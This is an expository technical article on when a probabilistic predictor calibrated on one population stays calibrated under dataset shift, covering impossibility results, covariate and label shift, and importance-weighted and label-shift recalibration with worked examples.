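# Calibration under dataset shift: why it cannot be guaranteed without assumptions, and which subpopulation assumptions make it achievable

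## Calibration as a property of a predictor and a population

A probabilistic predictor assigns each case a number between 0 and 1, which its users read as the chance of a yes-or-no outcome such as rain tomorrow, default on a loan, or pneumonia. The predictor is *calibrated* if, for every number it uses, the outcome occurs in that proportion of the cases given that number. For example, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, trace the idea to meteorologists, who wanted a way to assess rain forecasts.

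Calibration lets people act on a probability when they know nothing else about the case. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and leaving it at home on a wet day incurs a loss of 0.9, so carrying it minimizes expected loss whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. If the forecast is calibrated, someone who sees only the forecast can safely apply that threshold to it, even if a better forecaster could say much more about that day.

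A frequency is always a frequency in some population. A hospital may find its pneumonia predictor calibrated on last year's patients, but next winter's patients are a different population, and the predictor may be badly miscalibrated on them. Statisticians call such a change *dataset shift*. The problem of calibration under dataset shift is to determine when a predictor that is calibrated on one population will also be calibrated on another.

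### Measuring calibration

Each case has *features* X, the things we observe about it (an X-ray, an age, a cough), and a *label* Y, which is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. A population is a probability distribution D over pairs (X, Y). The *source* population, with distribution P, supplies the labelled data, and the *target* population, with distribution Q, is where someone will use the predictor. For a medical test, as *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* describes it, the source is the people whose data were used to develop the test, and the target is the patients who should benefit from it.

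The predictor is a function f of the features. The *true conditional probability* η(x) is the probability that Y = 1 among cases with features x. We observe only labels, not η, and we cannot estimate η by counting when hardly any two cases share the same features. The function η may also differ between source and target.

Calibration asks for less than f = η. It groups cases by the forecast they receive and compares averages. Writing E_D for an average over the population D, the predictor f is perfectly calibrated on D when

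E_D[Y | f(X) = p] = p for every value p that f takes.

Real predictors miss this by some amount, and the *calibration error* measures the amount:

CE_D(f) = E_D | E_D[Y | f(X)] − f(X) |.

This measure averages the absolute gap between each forecast value and the actual share of positives at that value, weighting each gap by how often the forecast occurs. Gopalan and Hu, like much of the literature, call it the expected calibration error, or ECE. Here is the sum for a forecaster who uses three values over 100 days, treating the 100 days as the whole population.

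| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Actual share | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The calibration error is 0.04.

A forecaster can have a low calibration error without being good. It rained on 44 of these 100 days, so a forecaster who announced 44% every morning would have a calibration error of zero. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, compares this constant forecast with η, which is also perfectly calibrated but distinguishes one day from another. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) reports that, on finite samples and under previously used calibration measures, announcing the base rate (the overall share of positives) gives a measured error no higher than announcing the true probabilities, and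 sometimes lower.

Gupta and colleagues prove that a predictor f is perfectly calibrated if and only if some function g of the features sorts cases into groups so that f(x) is the share of positives in x's group. If g gives every distinct x its own group, f is η. If g puts all cases in one group, f is the base rate. Every other calibrated predictor lies between these extremes. Wherever it groups cases with different values of η, its forecast is an average of those values, and that average can differ in a new population.

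Before that, one inequality, which is useful because it needs so little information:

CE_D(f) ≥ | E_D[Y] − E_D[f(X)] |.

The calibration error is at least the absolute difference between the base rate and the average forecast, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. Let R be the signed gap E_D[Y | f(X)] − f(X), so that the calibration error is E_D|R|. Averaging the share of positives over all the forecast groups gives the overall share, so E_D[R] = E_D[Y] − E_D[f(X)]. The absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values, because gaps of opposite sign cancel, so |E_D[R]| ≤ E_D|R|.

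In the table the forecasts average 0.46 and the base rate is 0.44, so the bound is 0.02, half the true error. The forecaster expected three rainy days too many at 0.6 and one too few at 0.9, and these mistakes partly cancel. Afrin and Shihab construct a population in which such mistakes cancel completely. Half the cases get a score of 1/4 but have an actual frequency of 3/4, and the other half get a score of 3/4 but have an actual frequency of 1/4. Forecasts and labels both average 1/2, so the bound is zero, although the calibration error is 1/2. A difference in means therefore proves miscalibration, but a predictor can be miscalibrated even when the means are equal. The bound equals the calibration error when every gap has the same sign, as happens with any predictor that gives all cases the same score.

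### Two kinds of case

Suppose the source contains equal numbers of two kinds of case, a and b. Cases of kind a are positive 90% of the time and cases of kind b 10% of the time, so η(a) = 0.9 and η(b) = 0.1. The predictor f outputs 0.5 for every case.

The forecast takes only one value, so there is only one group to check. Its share of positives is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which equals the forecast. So CE_P(f) = 0, and f is perfectly calibrated on the source, although it is 0.4 too low for every case of kind a and 0.4 too high for every case of kind b.

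This predictor is crude, but serious ones do the same thing on a smaller scale whenever they give one number to cases that differ. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease predictor that is calibrated over the general population and miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the total much. (Multicalibration, which demands calibration on many subpopulations at once, is a response to this.)

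If kind a grows to three quarters of the population and the rate of positives within each kind stays the same, the overall share of positives rises to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The same predictor still forecasts 0.5, so its calibration error is now 0.2. Afrin and Shihab call calibration "local to a distribution". CE_D(f) has the subscript D because whether f is calibrated is undefined until a distribution is specified.

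The example also shows a weakness of the formula. Suppose the predictor outputs 0.501 for kind a and 0.499 for kind b. Nobody would act differently on these forecasts, but they split the source into two groups, which raises the calibration error from 0 to 0.399. Gopalan and Hu use a similar two-point example to argue for smoother measures. The plain formula is still the easiest to follow when working out how a change of population affects a fixed predictor, but tiny differences between forecasts can dominate it.

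### How populations differ

In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009) define dataset shift as any difference between the joint distributions of features and labels in training and in use. Their example is a spam filter that takes a few years to develop, during which the spam changes.

That definition allows any change, so most work assumes something narrower. Under *covariate shift* (a covariate is a feature), the distribution of features changes while η(x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, when brightness and contrast are different. That η stays the same here is a further assumption, and it may not hold, because a shape that is almost certainly a pedestrian at noon may be more doubtful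 in the dark. The change in the mix of kinds a and b was also a covariate shift, so keeping η fixed does not by itself keep a predictor calibrated.

Under *label shift*, the share of positives changes while the distribution of features within each label stays the same. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia predictor trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and still used in January during an outbreak. Pneumonia produces the same symptoms in both months. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of patients with pneumonia cough and 9% of the others do. In August, about 1% of coughing patients have pneumonia. If 5% of all patients have it in January, the figure for coughing patients rises to about 34%. Label shift therefore changes η, and unless the features fully determine the label, a change in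 the base rate cannot be both label shift and covariate shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) describes these two as arguably the most popular assumptions about shift, and notes that critics find them insufficient for common tasks.

The *density ratio* w is how many times as common a case is in the target as in the source. If pensioners make up 20% of patients at the source clinic and 60% at the target clinic, a pensioner has w = 0.6/0.2 = 3 and everyone else has w = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Under covariate shift, w depends only on the features. Under label shift, it depends only on the label, and in the pneumonia example it is 50 for patients with the disease and about 0.95 for those without.

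For w to be finite, the source must contain every kind of case that the target does, a condition called *overlap*. A clinic whose records cover only adults has no overlap with a children's ward, so reweighting those records cannot make them represent the ward's patients. Lipton and colleagues cite lack of overlap as one reason why learning for a new population is impossible in general.

### What the user knows about the target

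A user may have no target data, as when a company sells a risk score to hospitals it has not yet worked with. The company can measure CE_P(f) as precisely as its records allow, but everything it believes about Q has to come from assumptions.

Often the target's features are available but its labels are not. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) defines this set-up under its usual name, unsupervised domain adaptation. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, gives the example of a bank that knows the features of every borrower in its current portfolio but will learn who defaults only later, if ever. From unlabelled cases, the user can learn how the features have shifted, the average forecast E_Q[f(X)] and, where overlap holds, the density ratio of the features. Unlabelled cases do not reveal the base rate E_Q[Y], so the user knows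 only one of the two terms in the lower bound.

Tasche's bank is slightly better off because it has an outside estimate of the share of borrowers who will default. If its forecasts average 2% and the estimate is 3%, the calibration error is at least 0.01, assuming the estimate is correct. Correcting the forecasts is harder than detecting the error, because many different adjustments would raise the average to 3%, and Tasche shows that choosing among them amounts to choosing an assumption about the shift.

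With some labelled target cases, the user can estimate calibration on the target directly. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), which studies sets of possible labels rather than probabilities, reaches a similar conclusion. If the shift is unrestricted, unlabelled inputs show how the features have changed, but only labelled target cases can show how the relationship between features and labels has changed. A small sample, however, gives imprecise estimates. The standard error of the estimated base rate can be as high as 0.125 with 16 random cases and 0.05 with 100. Checking each forecast value separately leaves even fewer labels for each estimate. A few labels therefore reduce how much the user has to assume, but the user still has to assume something.

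No method can guarantee calibration on a target without assumptions about it. In all three situations, we therefore start with a predictor f that has a small CE_P(f) and ask which assumptions relating P to Q, together with any target data the user has, are enough to keep CE_Q(f) small or to build a new predictor that is calibrated on Q.

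## Why no method can guarantee calibration on an arbitrary target

Suppose a user has labelled cases from the source and unlabelled cases from the target, and assumes nothing about how the target's labels relate to its features. A *method* is any procedure that turns such data into a predictor. For every method, there is a target on which its predictor has a calibration error of at least 1/2. This is a large error, since always predicting 50%, without looking at any data, never gives a larger one.

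### Two worlds with the same data

For any source distribution P and any distribution of the target's features, there are two possible target distributions, Q₀ and Q₁, that differ only in their labels. Every case has the label 0 under Q₀ and the label 1 under Q₁. The target's features may even have the same distribution as the source's, so that overlap holds perfectly.

The method receives source cases and target features. These are the same in both worlds, so it returns the same predictor f. In the first world no group of cases contains any positives, so the gap for each group is the forecast itself, and the calibration error is the average forecast, E[f(X)]. In the second world every group consists entirely of positives, so the gap is 1 − f(X) and the calibration error is 1 − E[f(X)]. Therefore

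CE_Q₀(f) + CE_Q₁(f) = E[f(X)] + (1 − E[f(X)]) = 1.

No method can guarantee a calibration error below 1/2 on an arbitrary target. Suppose a bank's forecasts of default average 2% over its current borrowers. Its calibration error is 0.02 if none of them defaults and 0.98 if all of them do. These two errors add up to 1 whatever the average forecast is, so at least one of them is always 1/2 or more.

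The value 1/2 is exact. A predictor that outputs 0.5 for every case puts all cases in one group, so its calibration error is |E_Q[Y] − 0.5|, which is at most 1/2 on any target. Any other predictor f has a larger error on some target, such as one where the label is 1 when f(X) is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The calibration error there is the average of the larger of f(X) and 1 − f(X), which is more than 1/2 unless f(X) is almost always 0.5. For example, a predictor that gives half the cases 0.1 and the other half 0.9 has a calibration error of 0.9 on such a target. A user who wants the smallest worst-case error therefore has to give every case the same forecast.

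Collecting more data does not help. With infinitely many source cases the method would know P exactly, and with infinitely many unlabelled target cases it would know the distribution of the target's features exactly, but both are the same in the two worlds. (Real methods also have to work from finite samples, which is a separate problem.)

Even if the guarantee only has to hold with high probability, no method can guarantee a calibration error below 1/2 with confidence above 50%. The samples are random, so f is random too. But for any samples the method receives, the errors in the two worlds add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. Any given set of samples is equally likely in both worlds. The probability of an error of at least 1/2 in the first world plus the probability of such an error in the second is therefore at least 1, so one of these probabilities must be at least 1/2.

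The same argument applies to a method that randomises, either by choosing its predictor at random or by adding noise to each forecast. Its random draws cannot depend on labels it has never seen, so the forecasts have the same distribution in both worlds. The error is still the average forecast in the first world and one minus that average in the second.

### What a calibrated predictor would reveal

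A second proof shows that the missing information is the target's base rate. The calibration error is always at least the absolute difference between the base rate and the average forecast. If a method guaranteed a calibration error of at most ε on every target, the base rate would therefore always lie within ε of the average forecast, which the user can compute from unlabelled cases. A hospital could find out roughly how many patients in any population have pneumonia by running the predictor on their X-rays, without diagnosing anyone. But the unlabelled cases are compatible with every base rate from 0 to 1. Whatever the average forecast is, either 0 or 1 is at least 1/2 away from it, so ε cannot be less than 1/2.

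The inequality is the only property of calibration error that this proof uses, so the proof applies to any measure of calibration that is never smaller than the difference between the base rate and the average forecast. It does not depend on the formula's sensitivity to tiny differences between forecasts.

If calibration is all the user wants, the base rate is also the only thing missing. Suppose the user's data and assumptions narrow the base rate down to a range. Giving every case the midpoint of the range guarantees a calibration error of at most half its width. No method can guarantee less, because any average forecast is at least half the width away from one of the two ends. So we have a general formula:

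smallest calibration error that a method can guarantee = (highest possible base rate − lowest possible base rate) / 2,

where "possible" means compatible with everything the user has observed and assumed. With no assumptions the base rate can be anything from 0 to 1, and the formula gives 1/2. Tasche's bank, which has an outside estimate that 3% of its borrowers will default, is at the other extreme. If it can trust the estimate, the highest and lowest rates coincide, and it can achieve perfect calibration by giving every borrower 3%. A calibrated predictor that also separates risky borrowers from safe ones takes more than the base rate.

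### Worlds that differ less

A user may rule out these two worlds because no hospital has a ward where every X-ray shows pneumonia, or one where none ever will. Ruling them out is an assumption, and we can then ask how much error remains under it.

Afrin and Shihab prove a version with less extreme label rates. All target cases have the same features and the same score, and the label is positive with probability 1/4 in one world and 3/4 in the other. The method returns a single number q, so its calibration error is |q − 1/4| in the first world and |q − 3/4| in the second. The larger of these is at least 1/4, half the distance between the two rates. Rates of 0 and 1 would raise the bound to 1/2, but the labels in each world would then be certain, unlike those in most real problems.

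No method can guarantee perfect calibration even when η(x) differs only slightly between the source and the target. Suppose it differs by at most d for every x, and the source's η always lies between d and 1 − d. The target's η could then be d higher than the source's for every x, or d lower for every x. The base rates of these two possible targets differ by 2d, so no method can guarantee a calibration error below d.

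A method that knows the source's η can guarantee a bound of exactly d on the calibration error by using that η as its forecast. In any group of cases that receive the same forecast, the share of positives is the average of the target's η over the group. Each of those values is within d of the forecast, so their average is too. The calibration error is therefore at most d. Unlike the midpoint forecast, this one still distinguishes between cases. Afrin and Shihab's pair corresponds to η = 1/2 and d = 1/4, and the original two worlds correspond to η = 1/2 and d = 1/2.

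Small values of d describe ordinary situations. With d = 0.05, patients whose risk is 30% in the source's records might have a 25% risk at one new hospital and a 35% risk at another, perhaps because the two hospitals distinguish pneumonia from bronchitis slightly differently. If the patients' recorded features have the same distribution at both hospitals, no one can use unlabelled data to tell the hospitals apart. A company that sells one predictor to both, without labels from either, must accept a possible error of 0.05.

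The requirement that η lie between d and 1 − d matters for rare outcomes. Suppose every borrower has a 2% risk in the source, and this risk can change by up to 5 percentage points in the target. The risk cannot fall below zero, so the possible base rates run from 0 to 7% and the unavoidable error is 0.035. A forecast of 3.5% achieves this. A bank that kept forecasting 2% could be wrong by 0.05.

A predictor that is calibrated on the source but is not η itself can have a calibration error much larger than d on the target. In the example with two kinds of case, the error rose from 0 to 0.2 although d was zero.

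Two possible targets can also differ widely even when both are plausible. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a source in which the feature is a single number, drawn from one bell curve for cases with label 0 and from another for cases with label 1. In the target, the feature's distribution mixes the same two curves in different proportions. This change is compatible with both covariate shift and label shift, and the paper shows that the two assumptions imply different error rates for the same classifier.

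The same problem arises in the pneumonia example, where about 9% of patients cough in August and about 13% in January. If this is label shift, 5% of the January patients have pneumonia. If it is covariate shift, a coughing patient still has about a 1% chance of pneumonia, and only about 0.14% of all January patients have it. Both assumptions are standard, and both fit the hospital's unlabelled records perfectly. A hospital that doesn't know which one holds cannot guarantee a calibration error below about 0.024, half the difference between the two base rates. That error is large for a disease that affects at most 5% of patients.

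### Accuracy and classification

Garg and colleagues' main theorem is about accuracy, the share of cases that a classifier gets right, not calibration. They suppose that we know the source distribution and the target's features completely, and prove that this determines an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target if and only if the data and the assumptions together determine the target's η.

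For yes-or-no labels, if we know η, we can compute the accuracy of any classifier. If two candidates for η remain, one is higher than the other on some group of cases. Two classifiers can agree outside this group while one answers yes to every case in it and the other answers no. The difference between their accuracies depends on the share of positives in the group, which differs between the two candidates. So we can't know the accuracy of both classifiers.

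Estimating the accuracy of every classifier therefore requires knowing all of η, whereas guaranteeing calibration requires knowing only the base rate. A bank that knows its overall default rate can produce calibrated forecasts, but it may not know how accurately a given classifier identifies defaulters.

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that producing an accurate classifier, rather than estimating the accuracy of one, can also be impossible, even under assumptions that sound strong. They assume covariate shift throughout and consider two further conditions. The first is that the source and target have similar features, in the sense that any two classifiers from a chosen class disagree about equally often on both populations. The second is that some single classifier in the class has a low error rate on both. They prove that covariate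 shift with only one of these conditions is not enough to guarantee an accurate classifier on the target.

*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the full statements. In both cases, there is a source distribution and a distribution of target features for which every method can fail. Whatever the method and sample size, the target can be labelled so that, with probability at least 1/2, the resulting classifier is wrong on at least half of the target cases.

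This can happen when the features are not similar. For example, suppose the source contains only patients under 60, none of whom has a certain disease, and all target patients are over 60. The classifiers in the chosen class are rules of the form "everyone older than t has the disease". In one world, no target patient has the disease, and the rule with t = 120 classifies everyone in both populations correctly. In another world, every target patient has it, and the rule with t = 60 classifies everyone correctly. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because no kind of patient occurs in both populations, so η cannot differ between the populations. The method receives the same data in both worlds, so it cannot distinguish them. Whatever classifier it returns, every yes is a mistake in the first world and every no is a mistake in the second, so its two error rates on the target add up to 1.

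The same example applies to calibration, so assuming covariate shift does not help with kinds of target cases absent from the source.

These theorems are stronger than the theorem about calibration in that they allow the user to assume more about the target, but weaker in that they rule out only accurate classification, which is harder to achieve than calibration. If a classifier is wrong on a share e of the target cases, and we read its answers as forecasts of 0 and 1, their calibration error is at most e. A method that guaranteed accurate classification would therefore also guarantee calibration, so where calibration cannot be guaranteed, accurate classification cannot be either. The reverse does not follow, because a constant forecast of the base rate is calibrated but can be useless for classification.

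Ben David and colleagues also examine the popular remedy of reweighting the source cases so that their features resemble the target's. They find pairs of tasks that no one could tell apart using the training data, where reweighting greatly improves the classifier in one task and makes it much worse in the other. According to Redko and colleagues, learning becomes possible when the features are similar and a single classifier does well on both populations. But checking that such a classifier exists usually takes some labelled target cases, which the user does not have here.

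### Prediction sets

A method can instead return a *prediction set* for each case, which is a set of labels meant to contain the true label in a stated proportion of cases. This proportion is called the coverage. Coverage can always be guaranteed, because a set of all possible labels always contains the true one. But when nothing is known about the target's labels, the sets have to be large to guarantee coverage.

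In *Conformal Calibration Transfer*, Doula (2026) calculates how large prediction sets must be to guarantee coverage without further assumptions when a system has labelled data from one sensor and must make predictions from another. Suppose there are K possible labels and a method guarantees coverage c on every target with the given features. In one such target, the labels are drawn uniformly at random, independently of the features. A set of s labels then contains the true one with probability s/K, so the sets must contain at least cK labels on average to reach coverage c. With 10 possible labels and 90% coverage, the average is at least 9 labels.

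This bound is exact as well. A method that ignores the case and always returns nine of the ten labels, leaving out one at random, has exactly 90% coverage on every target. So in the worst case, as with probabilities, a method that uses the data does no better than one that ignores it. With only two labels, 90% coverage requires an average of 1.8 labels per set, so at most one case in five gets a single label.

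Doula's bound requires the stated coverage only on average over all cases. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* considers the stricter requirement that the sets reach the stated coverage for each label separately, so a method with too little coverage on a rare disease fails. The proof again compares two worlds with the same observable data.

Suppose that 20% of the target's patients have an unusual rash, and that in one world none of them has disease c, while in the other all of them do. In both worlds, another 5% of patients have the disease without the rash. A method that guarantees 90% coverage for disease c may miss at most 10% of the patients who have it. In the second world, 80% of those patients have the rash, so the method can leave c off the list for at most one in eight patients with the rash and must include it for at least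 87.5%. In the first world, all of these entries are unnecessary. They add at least 0.2 × 0.875 = 0.175 diseases to the average list, compared with the shortest lists that would have been valid in that world. Unlimited unlabelled data and randomised rules do not remove this excess.

No single probability guarantees calibration on every target the way a prediction set containing every possible outcome guarantees coverage. Even the most cautious forecast, 0.5, can have a calibration error of 1/2.

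### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that every method fails on some target, so no method can guarantee calibration on an arbitrary one. A method can still succeed on a particular target, because each target has predictors that are calibrated on it, such as the one that assigns every case the target's base rate. A hospital that adopts a predictor from elsewhere may find that it is well calibrated, but the theorem does not establish how likely this is.

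Likewise, in the version with small changes, the calibration error of the source's η reaches d only if η changes by the full d for nearly every case, and in the same direction for cases with the same forecast. If η rises by d for half of the cases with each forecast and falls by d for the other half, the changes cancel and the error is zero.

Garg and colleagues developed a method for estimating a classifier's accuracy on the target. It sets a threshold on the classifier's confidence so that the share of source cases above the threshold equals the accuracy on the source, then uses the share of target cases above the same threshold as the estimate. On a range of image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues nevertheless state that it must fail on some shifts, as their theorem implies. The method works when the share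 of target cases above the threshold still matches the accuracy on the target, which the user cannot check without labels.

These results all apply to methods that have no target labels. A single labelled target case would be enough to tell the original two worlds apart. With 100 labelled cases drawn at random from the target, a user could use the share of positives among them as the predicted probability for every case. The expected calibration error would then be at most 0.05 however the population had shifted, although this forecast would not distinguish between cases.

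A user without target labels has to assume something that rules out some of the possible targets. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* gives covariate shift, label shift and a limit on the density ratio as examples of assumptions under which its impossibility result does not apply, because each excludes some targets that would otherwise fit the data. How much an assumption helps depends on which targets it excludes. It has to narrow the range of possible base rates for bare calibration, and the possible share of positives among the cases that receive each forecast for a predictor that distinguishes between cases.

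## Assuming that part of the distribution stays fixed: covariate shift and label shift

Covariate shift assumes that η(x) stays fixed, while label shift assumes that the distribution of features within each label stays fixed. Under either assumption, the source distribution and the target's feature distribution together normally determine the target's η. The user can then build a predictor that is calibrated up to sampling error, but has no guarantee if the assumption is false.

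### Covariate shift: weighting the source cases

Under covariate shift, an average over the target equals an average over the source in which each case counts w(x) times. For any quantity h(x, y) that depends on a case's features and label,

E_Q[h(X, Y)] = Σ Q(x) Q(y | x) h(x, y) = Σ w(x) P(x) P(y | x) h(x, y) = E_P[w(X) h(X, Y)].

The middle step replaces Q(x) with w(x)P(x), by the definition of the density ratio, and Q(y | x) with P(y | x), by the covariate shift assumption. (For continuous features, integrals replace the sums.) Setting h to 1 for the cases in some group and 0 for all others gives the group's size in the target. Setting h to 1 only for the positive cases in the group gives the number of positives. Dividing the second by the first gives the group's share of positives in the target, using only labels from the source.

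*Importance-weighted recalibration* applies this to groups of cases with similar forecasts. The user first estimates w, which needs no labels, often by pooling equal numbers of source and target cases and training a classifier to tell which population each case came from. If the classifier gives a case probability s of coming from the target, the estimate of w is s/(1 − s). In the example of the two clinics, pensioners are three times as common in the target, so three quarters of the pensioners in the pool come from it, which again gives w = 0.75/0.25 = 3. For everyone else, s is 1/3 and w is 0.5. The classifier's probabilities must also be calibrated, which the user can check because the origin of every pooled case is known.

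Next, the user sorts the labelled source cases into bins by forecast and computes a weighted share of positives in each bin. Suppose 100 source patients received a forecast of 0.3. Twenty of them are pensioners, of whom 12 are ill, and 18 of the other 80 are ill, so the forecast is calibrated on the source. The weighted share is

(3 × 12 + 0.5 × 18) / (3 × 20 + 0.5 × 80) = 45/100 = 0.45.

The refitted predictor gives 0.45 to every patient in this bin. The correction is large because the pensioners in the bin have a risk of 60% and the others 22.5%. If the original forecasts had equalled η, everyone in the bin would have had the same risk and the weights would have had no effect.

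The user can also fit a smooth curve to the weighted cases instead of using bins. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities, and Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve. Pampari and Ermon, and separately Park and colleagues, proposed weighted versions of temperature scaling in 2020, and many later methods take the same approach. But Gupta and colleagues prove that these curves cannot guarantee calibration on every distribution, even without shift. A curve that always rises gives different forecasts to cases with different scores. When scores vary continuously, hardly any two cases share a forecast, so estimating the share of positives at each forecast is as hard as estimating η itself. Even with unlimited data, no such method can guarantee that a new case has a 90% chance of receiving a forecast less than 0.2 away from the actual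 share. Bins avoid this problem by putting many cases in each group.

### What the weighting costs

For weighted bins, Gupta and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for finite samples, provided that the user knows w exactly and w always lies between two positive numbers L and U. Suppose there are n labelled source cases and B bins holding roughly equal numbers of them. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted share in every bin differs from the target's actual share by at most

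c (U/L)² √( B ln(6B/δ) / 2n ),

where c is a fixed constant, as long as n is at least c (U/L)² B ln²(6B/δ). The bound falls with the square root of the sample size, as it would without a shift, but the factor (U/L)² can be costly. For the two clinics U/L is 3/0.5 = 6, so the bound is 36 times as wide as it would be with equal weights, and getting back to the same width takes 36² = 1,296 times as many cases. This is a worst case. In the bin above, the weighted share is about as precise as one from 50 labelled target patients, so the weighting wastes only half of the sample.

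In practice the user has to estimate w, and the guarantee becomes much weaker. Gupta and colleagues show that the forecasts become calibrated in the limit if the largest error in the estimate of w, over all possible x, shrinks to zero as the samples grow. They give no bound on the error for any particular sample. Their argument also moves the difficulty to a different place, because estimating w everywhere requires further assumptions about how smooth or simple it is. With one yes-or-no feature, such as being a pensioner, that is easy. With X-rays, w is a function of thousands of pixels, and the classifier that separates the two populations may do so almost perfectly, which makes some weights enormous. And no weighting can make up for a lack of overlap. (Checks on weights and overlap belong to the tests a user should run before relying on the predictor.)

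### When covariate shift does no harm

Calibration requires less than matching the whole distribution of features. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that under covariate shift, the share of positives at each forecast stays the same if and only if the average of η among the cases with that forecast stays the same, a condition they call expectation consistency. This follows because a group's share of positives is the average of η over the group.

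In one of their examples, the feature is a number that tends to be negative in the source and positive in the target, but η and the forecast depend only on its distance from zero. Cases at −1 and 1 therefore have the same risk and the same forecast, so replacing one with the other does not affect calibration. For the two kinds of case a and b, however, a predictor that always forecasts 0.5 violates the condition, because the average of η at that forecast rises from 0.5 to 0.7 when kind a becomes more common.

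Dong and colleagues turn the condition into a training method that uses no density ratios. They add a second output to the network and train it on the source labels to estimate η. They then train the network so that, among cases with similar forecasts, this estimate has the same average in the source and in the target. The weakness is that nobody observes η on the target, so the estimate is an extrapolation for unfamiliar cases. If it were accurate everywhere, the user could adopt it as the forecast. The method needs it to be accurate only on average within each group of cases with similar forecasts, but the user cannot check even that without target labels.

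Dong and colleagues tested the method on three collections of digit images: MNIST and USPS, which are handwritten, and SVHN, which has photographs of house numbers. They used each collection in turn as the target and merged the other two as the source. They measured how closely the network's confidence in its chosen digit matched how often that digit was right. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points over ten runs, for LeNet-5, the smallest of their three networks. The importance-weighting method in the table is TransCal.

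| Target | No recalibration | Temperature scaling on source | Importance weighting | Expectation consistency | Recalibration with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.3 | 27.7 | 26.9 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| USPS | 22.9 | 22.7 | 21.8 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 61.9 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 21.5 | 1.0 |

Importance weighting hardly helped, probably because photographs of house numbers barely overlap with handwritten digits, so usable density ratios may not exist. The new method did far better, though its lead over the best of the other methods was small. A method that blends images to imitate the target had gaps of 9.1 on MNIST and 8.9 on USPS, and one based on worst-case training had a gap of 23.7 on SVHN. None of the methods calibrated nearly as well as recalibration with target labels. A network with a gap of 21.5 points is still badly miscalibrated, even if the gap was 61.9 before.

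### Label shift: correcting the forecasts

Write r_P for the base rate in the source and r_Q for the base rate in the target. Under label shift, positive cases look the same in both populations, and so do negative cases. Among target cases with features x, positives and negatives therefore occur in the proportion

r_Q P(x | 1) : (1 − r_Q) P(x | 0).

By Bayes' rule, P(x | 1) = η_P(x) P(x) / r_P and P(x | 0) = (1 − η_P(x)) P(x) / (1 − r_P), where η_P is the source's η. Substituting these, and cancelling P(x), gives

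η_Q(x) = w₁ η_P(x) / ( w₁ η_P(x) + w₀ (1 − η_P(x)) ),

with w₁ = r_Q / r_P and w₀ = (1 − r_Q) / (1 − r_P). These are the density ratios for positive and negative cases. The formula multiplies every case's odds of being positive by the same number, w₁/w₀. In the pneumonia example that number is about 53, which is why a coughing patient's risk rises from about 1% to about 34%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, show that the same formula corrects the share of positives in any bin of forecasts. A forecast is a function of the features, so if the distribution of features within each label stays fixed, the distribution of forecasts does too. A predictor that is calibrated on the source therefore becomes calibrated on the target once the user applies the formula to its outputs, even if it is far from η. Under covariate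 shift, the forecast alone is not generally enough to make the correction. In the bin of 100 patients, the user also had to know who was a pensioner to correct the forecast of 0.3 to 0.45.

The remaining unknown is r_Q, and there are two main ways to estimate it from unlabelled target cases. Lipton and colleagues' method uses the error rates of a classifier, which do not have to be low. Take coughing as the classifier's "yes". It occurs in 90% of patients with pneumonia and 9% of the others, and 13.05% of January's patients cough. So

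0.1305 = 0.9 r_Q + 0.09 (1 − r_Q), which gives r_Q = (0.1305 − 0.09) / (0.9 − 0.09) = 0.05.

Dividing by 0.81 magnifies any sampling error slightly. With a poor classifier that predicts positive for 52% of positives and 48% of negatives, the user would divide by 0.04 and magnify the error 25-fold.

The alternative is to apply the Bayes correction repeatedly. The user starts from the source's base rate, averages the forecasts over the target, uses that average as the new estimate of r_Q, corrects the forecasts with it, and repeats these steps until the estimate stops changing. This finds the base rate under which the target's features are most likely. According to Podkopaev and Ramdas, it tends to work better in practice than methods based on error rates. But the theory behind it requires the original predictor to be calibrated, which they describe as somewhat circular.

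They also bound the error of the corrected forecasts. For yes-or-no labels, the error in a bin on the target is at most 2κ times the error on the source, plus the larger of the errors in the two estimated weights divided by the smaller weight. Here κ is the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller, assuming neither is zero. For pneumonia κ is about 53, so the bound allows the error to grow very large. If someone estimates from the August records that 2% of coughing patients have pneumonia when the truth is 1%, the corrected January forecast is about 52% instead of 34%. Correcting for a large change in a rare outcome requires very accurate source forecasts, even when the user knows both base rates exactly.

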